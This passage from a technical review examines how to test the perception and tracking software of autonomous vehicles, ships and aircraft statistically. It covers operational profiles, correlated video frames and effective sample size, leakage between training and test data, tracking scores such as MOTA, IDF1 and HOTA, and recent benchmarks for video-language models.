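Wiesbrock, who works for a testing company, proposes building the profile as a statistical model. For obstacle detection on trains, engineers would list track types, signals, weather and other traffic, and divide each into classes, such as sharp and gentle curves for track. They would specify how often each class occurs and how the classes depend on one another, and an algorithm would fill in the remaining probabilities. Test cases would then be random draws from this model.

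Engineers should keep dividing the classes until the detector fails about equally often throughout each one. Suppose they stop at "poor visibility", and the detector misses 0.5 per cent of encounters in haze and 10 per cent in dense fog. If the poor-visibility recordings are nine-tenths haze and one-tenth dense fog, the miss rate for the class is 1.45 per cent. If poor visibility in service is half haze and half dense fog, the rate is 5.25 per cent, even when the test set and service have the same total share of poor visibility. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly divide classes this way systematically, but argues from earlier experiments that even a rough profile is better than combinatorial selection. A rough profile can still mislead, however, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) demonstrates that coarse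 operating records can turn an intentionally cautious reliability claim into an optimistic one.

Conditions also tend to occur together. If fog is present in 2 per cent of flying hours and 10 per cent of flying is at dawn, multiplying the two puts dawn fog at 0.2 per cent. If half of all fog occurs at dawn, the true figure is 1 per cent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, therefore compare whole combinations of conditions. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

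$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|\pi_k - \theta_k\right|$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of combination $k$ in the test set and $\theta_k$ is its share in operation. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no combinations. It is 0.19 between a mix with 1 per cent fog and one with 20 per cent.

If the miss rate within each combination stays the same, a change of mix can alter the overall miss rate by at most $D$. A distance of 0.05 therefore allows a change of up to 5 percentage points, which is 50 times a target miss rate of 1 in 1,000. When failures are rare, we need to know the miss rate in each condition even if the mixes match well.

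The shares in operation are estimated from limited data, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report the distance as a range. Their demonstration does not show how well real test sets match operation, because the scenarios are synthetic and the near-zero mismatch appears to result from using the test set's own counts as the operational data. The comparison also leaves out conditions outside the operational domain, which a vehicle may still meet.

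### Is a representative set of images impossible?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that in most of computer vision it probably is, and that held-out test sets have little statistical foundation. They start from a formula for the expected squared error of a test score:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(\hat p - \bar p)^2\right] = \mathrm{E}[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

The test set has $n$ images out of $N$ that could occur. The model's accuracy is $\hat p$ on the test set and $\bar p$ on all possible images, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its success across images. The most important term is $\rho$, the correlation between an image being in the test set and the model getting it right. In a random sample, $\rho^2$ averages about $1/N$, which cancels the $N$ in the next term, so the error shrinks as the sample grows. In any other sample, $\rho$ may be larger, and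 we can't determine its value from the sample alone.

Goldman and Tsotsos then suppose that $\rho$ is 0.1, a small correlation by the standards of social science, and that the test set contains half of all possible images. The score would be only as accurate as a score from 100 randomly chosen images. They conclude that keeping the error within five percentage points takes at least half of all possible images, or $5 \times 10^{19}$ if there are $10^{20}$.

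This conclusion does not follow, because $\rho$ cannot stay at 0.1 as the sample gets smaller. A bound in the same paper limits $\rho^2$ to at most $n/(N-n)$ when the sample is less than half the population. For a million images out of $10^{20}$, the correlation cannot exceed one in 10 million. A correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the test set contains at least about 1 per cent of all possible images. The number of possible images does not prevent random sampling from working either, because the zero-failure formula does not contain $N$.

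If nobody knows how the images were selected, the score could be badly wrong at any sample size. The size of the error depends on how strongly the selection favours easy cases. Suppose a model fails in 2 per cent of encounters, and a crew is half as likely to record those encounters as the others. The test will show a failure rate of about 1 per cent, whether it includes a thousand encounters or a billion. A developer could look for such a bias by recording a smaller random sample in service and comparing the two results.

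There is also good evidence that how a sample is selected matters. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random sample of ten. They also cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, even though researchers had assembled the new sets the same way as the old ones.

Reweighting can correct a biased sample if the available information fully explains which cases were included and every kind of case had some chance of inclusion. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that image collections can meet these conditions, since a picture that is not online cannot enter a set collected from the internet. Transport developers are in a better position because they can record continuously on known routes, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using traffic surveys and weather archives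 to estimate the proportions of different operating conditions. Developers still have to show that weather, place and time account for most of the difference between the recordings and real service. Goldman and Tsotsos would prefer to assess how a model reaches its decisions, but that assessment alone would not produce a failure rate.

### Weighting local failure rates by the profile

Dong and colleagues, a group led from the University of Liverpool, build the operational profile into the estimate itself. Their reliability assessment model divides all possible inputs into $m$ small cells and calculates

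$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i \, \lambda_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier gets an input in that cell wrong. The cells have to be small enough for all inputs in one cell to share a correct label. The density of the collected data supplies $Op_i$, and running the classifier on many random inputs from the cell supplies $\lambda_i$.

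In a demonstration with points on a square divided into 62,500 cells, the classifier got 1.8 per cent of the test points wrong. Averaging over all cells equally gave a failure rate of 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by the profile raised it to 0.49 per cent, because the errors clustered where data were common. Dong and colleagues take the gap between the test error and the equal-weight average as a sign that the classifier is robust to small changes in its input. But if the test points were random draws from the profile, 1.8 per cent is an unbiased estimate of the same failure rate as the weighted figure, and 0.49 per cent, which is almost four times lower, needs a justification.

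The labels may be part of the explanation. Cells with conflicting labels count as complete failures, which is cautious. Cells without labelled data get their label from a vote among the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the cell gets the wrong label and counts as having no failures. Dong and colleagues accept that regions like this would need another solution, such as labels from people.

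The space of possible images has far too many cells to check. For a simulated underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested small variations of randomly chosen recordings. This again assumes that the recordings follow the profile, which they say may not hold because developers usually collect balanced training data. If the recordings contain no fog, the estimate omits failures in fog. The method also covers only classification, not position, timing or tracking, and they removed images with several labels, which would exclude many ordinary traffic scenes. The method can show how a known profile changes the failure rate around recorded cases, but a developer still has to obtain the profile and find the missing conditions.

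### Wrong labels

Even a perfectly representative sample needs correct labels. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 per cent of aircraft, and 0.5 per cent of the objects labelled as aircraft are birds or specks of cloud. If the detector correctly ignores these objects, the scoring program counts each one as a miss, and the measured miss rate is about 0.6 per cent. A test of 2,995 labelled aircraft would contain about 15 of these false misses. Subtracting the label error rate afterwards works only if the testers know it precisely. If they know only that it is between 0.4 and 0.6 per cent, the detector's own miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.2 per cent.

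Reviewing every reported miss by hand solves this problem, but it cannot reveal aircraft that the labellers and the detector both overlooked. If 10,000 aircraft pass the camera and both overlook the same ten, the test shows no misses and supports an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the miss rate, when the true rate is 0.1 per cent.

Finding these shared errors requires a source that does not depend on the image, such as the satellite-navigation positions recorded aboard the other aircraft. The zero-failure bound applies to this check too. Showing that labellers overlook fewer than 1 aircraft in 10,000 requires comparing the labels for about 30,000 independent aircraft with that source and finding none missing.

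### Using the same test set again

Choosing among 100 finished models raises the requirement from 2,995 failure-free encounters to about 7,600, because each model gets its own chance to pass by luck. With $M$ models, a team can keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5 per cent by allowing each one only $5/M$ per cent, which multiplies the number of tests by

$$\frac{\ln(20M)}{\ln 20}$$

This is about 2.5 for 100 models and 4.1 for 10,000. The increase is modest because the models do not depend on the test results.

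The number of tests needed rises much faster when each result influences the next model. Suppose a team learns after each round only whether the new version scored better than the last, and uses that to decide what to try next. Ten rounds can lead to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different final models, which multiplies the number of tests needed by 3.3. A hundred rounds multiply it by 24.

Developers who can see which encounters a detector missed can retrain it on them. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 per cent will miss about ten of 1,000 encounters. If the team retrains it until it detects those ten, a repeat of the test shows no misses, which gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 0.3 per cent on the miss rate. If the retraining helped only with those recordings, the detector still misses 1 per cent of encounters in service.

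Tuning of this kind may partly explain why classifiers did worse on the new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. Slightly harder images would also lower the scores, so the drop alone does not show how much tuning contributed. A developer can prevent such tuning by keeping the final test set away from the people who train the model and using it only once.

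## How many independent tests are there in an hour of video?

At ten frames a second, an hour of video contains 36,000 frames. If the camera followed one ship for the whole hour, those frames record a single encounter and give little evidence about the next ship. A developer who counted each frame as a separate test and found no misses could still put 36,000 into the zero-failure bound and claim a miss rate below 1 in 12,000.

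### Why neighbouring frames fail together

Neighbouring frames show the same object against the same background, in the same light and through the same lens. If haze hides a white hull in one frame, it will probably still hide it a tenth of a second later. A drop of water on the lens or a poor exposure setting can also last for many frames. Trackers use earlier estimates to interpret each new frame, so one bad estimate can spoil the next few.

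*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the same pattern in software generally. A system's inputs usually change gradually, so once they reach a region where the software fails, they tend to stay there for a while.

Some errors come and go from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car's perception system misjudging the position of an oncoming car. The errors can be independent of each other if rain causes them, but they will recur in every frame if the cause is the other car's reflective surface.

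### The effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that carry as much information as a larger set of related ones. For $N$ frames in clips of $m$ frames each, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation of errors within a clip. If $r$ is 0, a miss in one frame reveals nothing about the other frames in the clip. If $r$ is 1, the model either detects the object in every frame of a clip or misses it in every frame. The denominator comes from survey statistics, where Kish proposed it in 1965 for samples drawn in groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers tested on several texts by the same person.

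Suppose a test has 200 clips of 600 frames, or 120,000 frames in total, and the model misses nothing.

| Correlation within a clip | Effective number of frames | Upper bound on the miss rate per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 | 0.0025% |
| 0.01 | about 17,200 | 0.017% |
| 0.1 | about 1,970 | 0.15% |
| 0.3 | about 664 | 0.45% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 removes most of the apparent evidence, because each frame is correlated with the 599 others in its clip. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the frame rate, to give 1,200 frames per clip, raises the effective number of frames only from 664 to 665. Spreading the original 120,000 frames over 2,000 clips of 60 frames would raise the effective number to about 6,400 if the correlation stayed the same. The correlation would probably be higher in shorter clips, though, and a six-second clip may be too short to contain a whole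 encounter.

A correlation of 0.3 could mean that the model misses 30 per cent of frames in a few bad clips and none in the rest. In that case, finding no misses in 200 clips shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1.5 per cent of clips are bad. The model then misses less than 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 per cent of all frames, which is the figure in the table. The formula describes how much an average varies, so using it for a test with no failures is an approximation, but this pattern is close to the worst case for a correlation of 0.3.

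The value of $r$ is an average over all pairs of frames in a clip, including frames almost a minute apart. If the correlation instead fades steadily with time, a different approximation applies, which *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses to compare data with different amounts of dependence:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N \, \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring frames only. If it is 0.9, the 120,000 frames are worth about 6,300 independent ones, almost ten times as many as with a constant correlation of 0.3. Correlation caused by spray on the lens may fade in seconds, but correlation caused by a ship painted the colour of the sea lasts for the whole clip. A developer who measures only the correlation between neighbouring frames, and assumes that it fades, can therefore greatly overestimate the number of independent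 tests.

### When the model misses nothing

A developer estimates $r$ by comparing how much the miss rate varies between clips with how much the results vary overall. If the model misses nothing, neither varies, so the estimate is zero divided by zero and the test is compatible with any value of $r$.

The cautious choice is to set $r$ to 1 and count 200 tests, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the share of clips in which the model misses the object. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about language models, likewise treats a group of perfectly correlated results as a single observation. An estimate of $r$ from an earlier version of the model that did miss some objects might justify a smaller upper bound on the share of frames missed. But that estimate will be too low if retraining has removed the scattered errors and left the persistent ones.

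Salako and Zhao show that in some situations a series of tests without failures gives less confidence than one with a few. This is probably because an unreliable system can also pass many tests in a row if they largely repeat one another, and a few isolated failures would be evidence against such strong dependence. Assuming independence still gives a cautious result in some of their cases. However, they warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

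Counting each clip as a test may still overstate the number of independent tests, because clips from one drive, voyage, flight or site share weather, equipment and often traffic. If the 200 clips came from 20 flights and the clips within each flight succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent tests, and the upper bound would be 14 per cent of flights.

Public maritime datasets also contain far more frames than recordings. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes MVTD, a dataset for testing trackers, which has about 150,000 annotated frames from only 182 videos. If a tracker never failed on MVTD, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.002 per cent if every frame were independent and 1.6 per cent if each video counted once. The bound would be higher if several videos came from the same voyage.

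### Long gaps in detection

Dependence also changes how misses are arranged in time. Suppose a model misses an object in 1 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in ten given frames in a row is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

If a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, it is

$$0.01 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.4\%$$

The miss rate per frame is 1 per cent in both cases. At ten frames a second, dependent misses would cause a gap in detection of at least one second about every four minutes, while independent misses would cause one about once in 300 billion years.

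Trackers can bridge short gaps by predicting where an object has gone, so the length of a gap matters. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With the figures above, the probability of 14 consecutive misses is $10^{-28}$ if they are independent and about 0.25 per cent if they are not. Anyone who multiplied per-frame miss rates in a safety argument would conclude that this crash was practically impossible.

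In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted this kind of model to real driving data. They ran the perception software from Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the 1,000 recorded scenes of the nuScenes dataset. They estimated how likely a detected object was to stay detected and a missed one to stay missed, separately for different positions around the car and degrees of occlusion. They report detection rates for these conditions but no overall correlation that another developer could reuse, and its value would depend on the detector, the sensors and the place.

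*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, found in simulations that the length of the gaps mattered much more than the detection rate in whether a car avoided a collision. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

A test report should therefore include the longest gap in detection for each object. *Following the Flow* (2026), which tests a detector for small objects, turns each object's record into a sequence of hits and misses, then reports the longest run of misses and the average length of unbroken detection. The tester also has to decide whether an identity switch, when a tracker gives an object a new identity, counts as a break.

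The longest gap in a whole test set tends to grow as developers record more data, so two models can be compared on this measure only if they are tested on the same recordings. The labels also have to be frequent enough to catch short gaps. nuScenes has labels only twice a second, so a gap of 0.4 seconds can fall entirely between two labels.

### Keeping test journeys apart from training journeys

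If developers shuffle all their frames and set some aside for testing, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training data. The model can then score well by memorizing its training data.

*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) measures the effect on several image collections. On VisDrone, a collection of pictures taken from drones, a small detector scored 38.0 on randomly chosen validation images and 29.1 on the separate test set. The score is mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality with a maximum of 100. The test images may have been harder, but a comparison on pictures of wheat helps to separate that explanation from the effect of random splitting. With a random split, the detector scored 80.0 in validation and 61.5 on the test set. Keeping related images together lowered the validation score to 70.0, while the test score was 62.5. The test score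 changed little, so the validation score had become a better guide to the detector's performance.

Training on the first part of a recording and testing on the rest still inflates the test score. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares ways of splitting video for a different task, separating an image into surface colour and lighting. The quality score was 17.65 decibels when the test frames were chosen at random, 17.28 when they came later in the same scenes as the training frames, and 16.16 when they came from new scenes. Splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation because the later frames still showed the same characters, materials and lighting.

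Even separate journeys can pass through the same places. NAVSIM is a benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6 per cent of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They split the data again by area, which cut the overlap to 0.2 per cent, and trained each type of model on both splits. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither was trained on.

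The three types of model that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the new split. A model without sensors, which could not recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. The two versions of the model with the largest loss differed by 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same spot, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The models trained on the original split also drew roads hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible ones.

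There is some evidence against such a large effect. Löwens and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of one model's training data and found no drop in its score there. They used scenes that a computer had partly redrawn from new viewpoints. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original recordings and two other models, and both models scored about 11 points lower in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues leave open whether redrawn scenes would show the same effect.

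Memory of places also seems to affect perception. Poh and colleagues found that a geographic split of nuScenes lowered one system's detection score from 0.418 to 0.328 and its tracking score from 0.386 to 0.277. The test scenes differed between the splits, so harder scenes may explain some of the drop. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) had already shown large drops for models that draw road maps from camera images.

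The right way to split the data depends on the claim being tested. Holding out whole voyages is enough for a single ferry route, but a developer who wants to sell the same detector for other harbours has to hold out whole harbours.

Developers can also check an existing split for leakage by adding shared images to the training and test data and measuring how much the detection scores rise. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) found that, starting from a clean split, each of the first two additions raised the scores by more than 12 per cent. When the split already shared images, further additions never raised them by more than 5 per cent. A small increase is therefore a warning sign, though a model already close to the maximum score would also have little room to improve.

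### Scoring encounters and resampling clips

Scoring whole encounters instead of frames can change which model looks better. Ghosh and colleagues compared the AirTrack system with and without its false-alarm filter, using held-out recordings and flight tests that included a drone and a helicopter flying towards each other from opposite ends of a runway. Turning the filter on lowered the share of aircraft found per image from 47.8 to 46.3 per cent, but raised the share of encounters detected from 95.4 to 96.4 per cent.

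Encounter scores also show how small many tests are. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) reports ten head-on encounters between aircraft. The system had to find the other aircraft in 31 consecutive frames, the shortest run that produced no false alarms in the tests. The average detection range was 1,560 metres, with a standard error of 109 metres, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1,310 to 1,810 metres. Even if a system detects all ten aircraft in such a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26 per cent.

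Some errors within an encounter can also matter much more than others. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score errors by effects such as the braking or steering they would require, then combine the scores for each track. On two driving datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for concern. They recommend the method for finding failures worth examining, not as a replacement for closed-loop testing.

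When a test contains misses, resampling whole clips gives an interval that allows for dependence within each clip. A program draws 200 clips at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and calculates the miss rate. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. If several clips come from one journey, the program should draw whole journeys instead. Poh and colleagues resampled whole drives 2,000 times for this reason, and the largest loss they found, 6.0 points, had an interval of 4.7 to 7.6.

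Suppose a model misses the object in every frame of two clips and in no frame of the other 198. Its miss rate is 1 per cent. Resampling individual frames gives an interval of about 0.94 to 1.06 per cent, while resampling clips gives 0 to 2.5 per cent. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because there are only two bad clips to resample. An exact calculation for two failures in 200 tests gives 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

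Resampling fails when there are no misses, because every new sample also has none and the confidence interval has zero width. The developer then has to use the zero-failure bound, counting each independent clip or journey as one test.

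## How do perception models fail on long video with many moving objects?

Even if a detector finds every ship in every frame, the vehicle's estimate of where one of them is going can still be wrong. A single image does not show motion, so a tracker must estimate it from successive detections of the same object. If the tracker links a detection to the wrong object, the error can persist after the objects are easy to tell apart again.

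### How a tracker works and where it goes wrong

Suppose a harbour ferry's camera records two kayaks and a motorboat at ten frames a second. A typical dedicated tracker repeats four steps for every frame:

1. Detect: a model draws a box around each boat it finds.
2. Predict motion: a filter estimates where each known boat should be by now, usually by assuming constant speed and direction.
3. Match: an algorithm pairs the new boxes with the predicted positions, choosing the combination that fits best overall in position and often in appearance. It leaves out pairs that are too far apart.
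4. Create and delete tracks: an unmatched box starts a new track, usually once it has appeared in several frames. A track with no matching box survives for a set time before the tracker deletes it.

Detection fails during an occlusion, for example when the motorboat passes in front of the kayaks. It can also fail when the kayaks overlap and the detector draws one box around both. The tracker then has two tracks and only one box to match to them.

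Motion prediction bridges such gaps, but the predicted position drifts from the true one. If a hidden object accelerates at a constant rate $a$, the prediction is wrong by $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after $t$ seconds. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared behind a lorry is 6 metres from its predicted position after two seconds and 24 metres after four. When the car reappears, the tracker may treat it as a new one.

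Matching is hardest when similar objects meet. If two people in dark coats walk towards each other, meet and turn back, a filter that assumes constant velocity predicts that they will walk past each other, so the tracker may exchange their identities when they separate. Comparing their appearance could prevent this, but their dark coats do little to distinguish them.

Waiting for several detections before starting a track avoids false alarms but delays the response to a real object. If a tracker deletes a track after one second without a detection, it will give a new identity to a kayak that was hidden for two seconds. If it waits ten seconds, it may attach the old track to a different boat that appears nearby. After an absence of minutes, the predicted position is useless, and the tracker can recover the object's identity only by recognising its appearance, which is called re-identification.

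An early mistake can persist because the tracker compares each new box with the track's recent past. Once two people have exchanged identities, every later detection fits the wrong track well, so nothing in the following frames reveals the mistake. A wrong match also distorts the estimated speed. If the two people are half a metre apart, a jump from one to the other between frames looks like an extra 5 metres per second at 10 frames per second. The filter smooths out the jump but takes several frames to recover.

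Losing a track's history costs time too. Suppose each measured position has a typical error of 0.3 metres, and the planner needs the object's speed to within about 0.5 metres per second. Two positions measured $T$ seconds apart give a typical speed error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.3}{T}$$

so the tracker needs about 0.85 seconds of observation. Using the frames in between shortens this somewhat. Every time the tracker discards the history, the wait begins again, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 17 metres in the meantime.

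### MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA

Researchers usually summarise tracking errors in one of three scores. All three rely on hand-labelled data in which each object keeps one identity throughout the video.

MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy) adds up three kinds of error and divides by the number of labelled positions:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false boxes} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{labelled positions}}$$

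MOTA counts an identity switch once, in the frame where the object's identity number first differs from the previous match. An identity change that lasts the rest of the video therefore lowers MOTA by the same amount as missing the object in a single frame.

IDF1 pairs whole tracks instead. Each labelled object gets at most one of the tracker's identity numbers, and the program chooses the pairs that agree in the most frames. If $C$ is the number of positions that agree, $X$ the number of the tracker's remaining boxes and $M$ the number of remaining labelled positions, then

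$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2C}{2C + X + M}$$

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argue that MOTA gives too much weight to detection and IDF1 too much to identity. They propose HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) to balance the two. At a given threshold for how closely boxes must overlap, *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking methods, gives the formula as

$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{c} A(c)}{TP + FN + FP}}, \qquad A(c) = \frac{TPA(c)}{TPA(c) + FNA(c) + FPA(c)}$$

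Here $TP$, $FN$ and $FP$ are the numbers of matched boxes, misses and false boxes. The sum runs over every matched box $c$, and $A(c)$ measures how consistently the tracker identifies that object over the whole video. $TPA(c)$ counts the frames in which the same object has the same identity number as in $c$. $FNA(c)$ counts the object's other labelled positions, and $FPA(c)$ counts the other boxes with that identity number. The final score is the average over 19 overlap thresholds, from 5 to 95 per cent.

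Suppose a tracker detects one object perfectly for 1,000 frames but gives it a new identity halfway. MOTA counts one error in 1,000, which gives 99.9 per cent. For IDF1, only one of the two identities can pair with the object, so 500 positions agree, 500 boxes are left over, and so are 500 labelled positions:

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2 \times 500}{2 \times 500 + 500 + 500} = 50\%$$

Every box shares its identity number with half of the object's positions, so $A(c)$ is always 0.5 and the HOTA score is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 71 per cent. Other errors produce very different combinations of scores. Each example below has 1,000 labelled positions in total and perfectly placed boxes.

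| Error | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object gets a new identity halfway | 99.9% | 50% | 71% |
| One object gets a new identity after 900 frames | 99.9% | 90% | 91% |
| Two objects, each in view for 500 frames, exchange identities halfway | 99.8% | 50% | 58% |
| One object leaves after 500 frames, and a second one arrives and gets its identity | 100% | 50% | 71% |
| The tracker loses one object halfway and never finds it again | 50% | 67% | 50% |
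| The tracker misses one object for 10 frames but keeps its identity | 99% | 99.5% | 99% |

A tracker that loses an object halfway scores higher on IDF1 than one that keeps detecting it under a new identity, even though the second tracker is more useful to a vehicle trying to avoid the object. MOTA, by contrast, doesn't penalize a tracker for giving a newly arrived ship the identity of one that has left, because it counts a change in an object's identity number as an error but not the reuse of another object's number. If the tracker also carries over the old ship's course and speed, the planner will start with a false prediction for the new ship.

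HOTA is the most informative of the three, but different errors can produce similar HOTA scores. If a tracker never confuses identities but its boxes overlap the labelled ones by only 72 per cent, it passes 14 of the 19 thresholds and scores 74 per cent, close to the 71 per cent for the identity change with perfect boxes. Luiten and colleagues split HOTA into separate scores for detection, identity and position, which would distinguish these two trackers. In their user study, HOTA agreed better than MOTA or IDF1 with people's judgements of tracking quality, but the participants were not judging collision risk.

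Collision avoidance needs an accurate position and velocity for each relevant object early enough to act. A new identity number does no harm if the tracker carries over the object's motion history. It matters much more if the new track has to estimate velocity from scratch, or if two objects exchange velocities along with their identities. The timing of a switch also matters, but all three scores are the same whether the other ship is five kilometres or 50 metres away when it happens. A more useful test would record, for each encounter, how long the vehicle had no usable velocity estimate and how large the velocity error was near the closest approach.

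### What recent tests on video measure

Much recent research on following objects through video concerns video-language models, which take video and a written question and reply in text. *QTrack* (Ashraf, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) and *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) test whether such models can report an object's position over time. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, 2026) use questions that a model should be able to answer only if it has followed the right object or person.

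| Test | Length of video | What the model follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOT26 (Ashraf and colleagues) | 5 to 6 frames | One target in 900 cases, two to five in 100 | QTrack's boxes are off-centre by 45 pixels on average |
| Longer clips (Ashraf and colleagues) | Four clips of 50 frames | People in crowded dance scenes | QTrack: HOTA 30%, IDF1 35%, 21 identity switches |
| Molmo2-Track (Clark and colleagues) | Mostly 10 to 30 seconds, at most about 2 minutes | 2.66 objects per question on average | Molmo2-8B: HOTA 57.5%; Gemini 3 Pro: 29.1% |
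| VSTAT (Yu and colleagues) | Varies; synthetic clips start at 5 seconds | Depends on the question | Best model about 44%; people 90.5% |
| Outfit questions (Al-Ratrout and colleagues) | Television episodes of about 20 minutes | One named character | Best open model 38%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 61%; guessing 20% |

More capable general-purpose models have come out since these tests, so the scores may be out of date. The scores also cannot be ranked against each other, because each test measures something different.

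RMOT26 gives the model a box around each target in the first frame, and the model has to follow the target through the rest. The clips are only five or six frames long, so tracking errors have little time to occur. A model could even copy the first box instead of tracking. If a target 100 pixels wide moves sideways by 5 pixels per frame, the copied box still overlaps it by 60 per cent (intersection over union) after five frames. After 50 frames there is no overlap. To discourage copying, Ashraf and colleagues trained QTrack to respond differently when they replaced the later frames with repeats of the first. They state that the short clips do not measure re-identification after a long absence or changes of identity over a full video.

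The longer QTrack test does not fill this gap. It has only four clips, which were not chosen for long disappearances, and the model receives all 50 frames at once, whereas a vehicle has to act before the later frames exist. A count of identity switches is also hard to interpret on its own, because a tracker that detects fewer objects has fewer chances to switch them. In this test, Qwen2.5-VL, another video-language model, had fewer switches than QTrack (18 versus 21) but slightly lower HOTA and IDF1 scores.

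RMOT26's main motion score is also incomplete, because it compares the direction and speed of the predicted box with those of the target but ignores the distance between them. TempRMOT, a specialised tracker that follows objects matching a written description, tied with QTrack on this score at 0.30, although its boxes were off-centre by an average of 510 pixels. A planner that received the right speed but the wrong position for an object could still steer into it.

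On Molmo2-Track, the 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo2 got a HOTA of 83.0 per cent for animals and 48.0 per cent for people in street scenes and similar footage. The number of targets does not explain the gap, since questions about animals and people both averaged about 1.6 targets. People may have been harder to track because others in the footage looked similar. Questions about sports and dancers involved more targets, and the model scored 54.8 per cent for sports and 63.5 per cent for dancers.

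These HOTA scores are not comparable with those of ordinary trackers. Molmo2 marks an object with a point instead of a box, and any point on the object counts as correct. Clark and colleagues also scored only one frame per second, so a brief identity swap between two scored frames would not affect the score. Molmo2 takes two frames per second, up to 384 frames, which covers a little over three minutes. For longer videos, it spaces the frames further apart. It sometimes produced the same point for every frame, particularly on long videos or those with many similar objects.

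The choice of score could hide a failure in crowded scenes. Clark and colleagues tested VideoMolmo, an earlier model, on dancers. It scored 53.8 out of 100 for how well its outlined areas matched the targets, but only 7.2 for placing points on the correct dancers. They found that in crowds, models tended to outline large groups that included the right person without singling that person out.

Molmo2's training data included footage from cars and drones, but the benchmark uses clips of animals, pedestrians, sports and dancers, plus 28 of general scenes. Even a very high score on it would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles driving or flying.

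### When a model loses track of events

The questions in VSTAT require a model to keep track of changes throughout a video. In one task, a die rolls across a surface and the model has to count how often a certain face lands on the bottom. In another, someone hides an object under one of three cups and moves the cups around. A single missed event can make the final answer wrong. If a model recognises each event correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it has a 36 per cent chance of recognising 20 events without a mistake.

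The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 44 per cent, modestly better than always giving the most common answer. Molmo2, one of the two best open-weight models, scored below that baseline. Its training on tracking objects apparently did not transfer to these more complex tasks.

To find out why the models failed, Yu and colleagues replaced the video in a few simple tasks with a written description of each event. Leading models then answered perfectly. With the video itself, scores dropped to the level of guessing once clips were longer than ten seconds. Slowing down five-second clips, so that the model could not skip over brief events, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only from 51.4 to 53.6 per cent. The problem therefore lay mostly in recognising the events, rather than in missing frames or in following the sequence of events.

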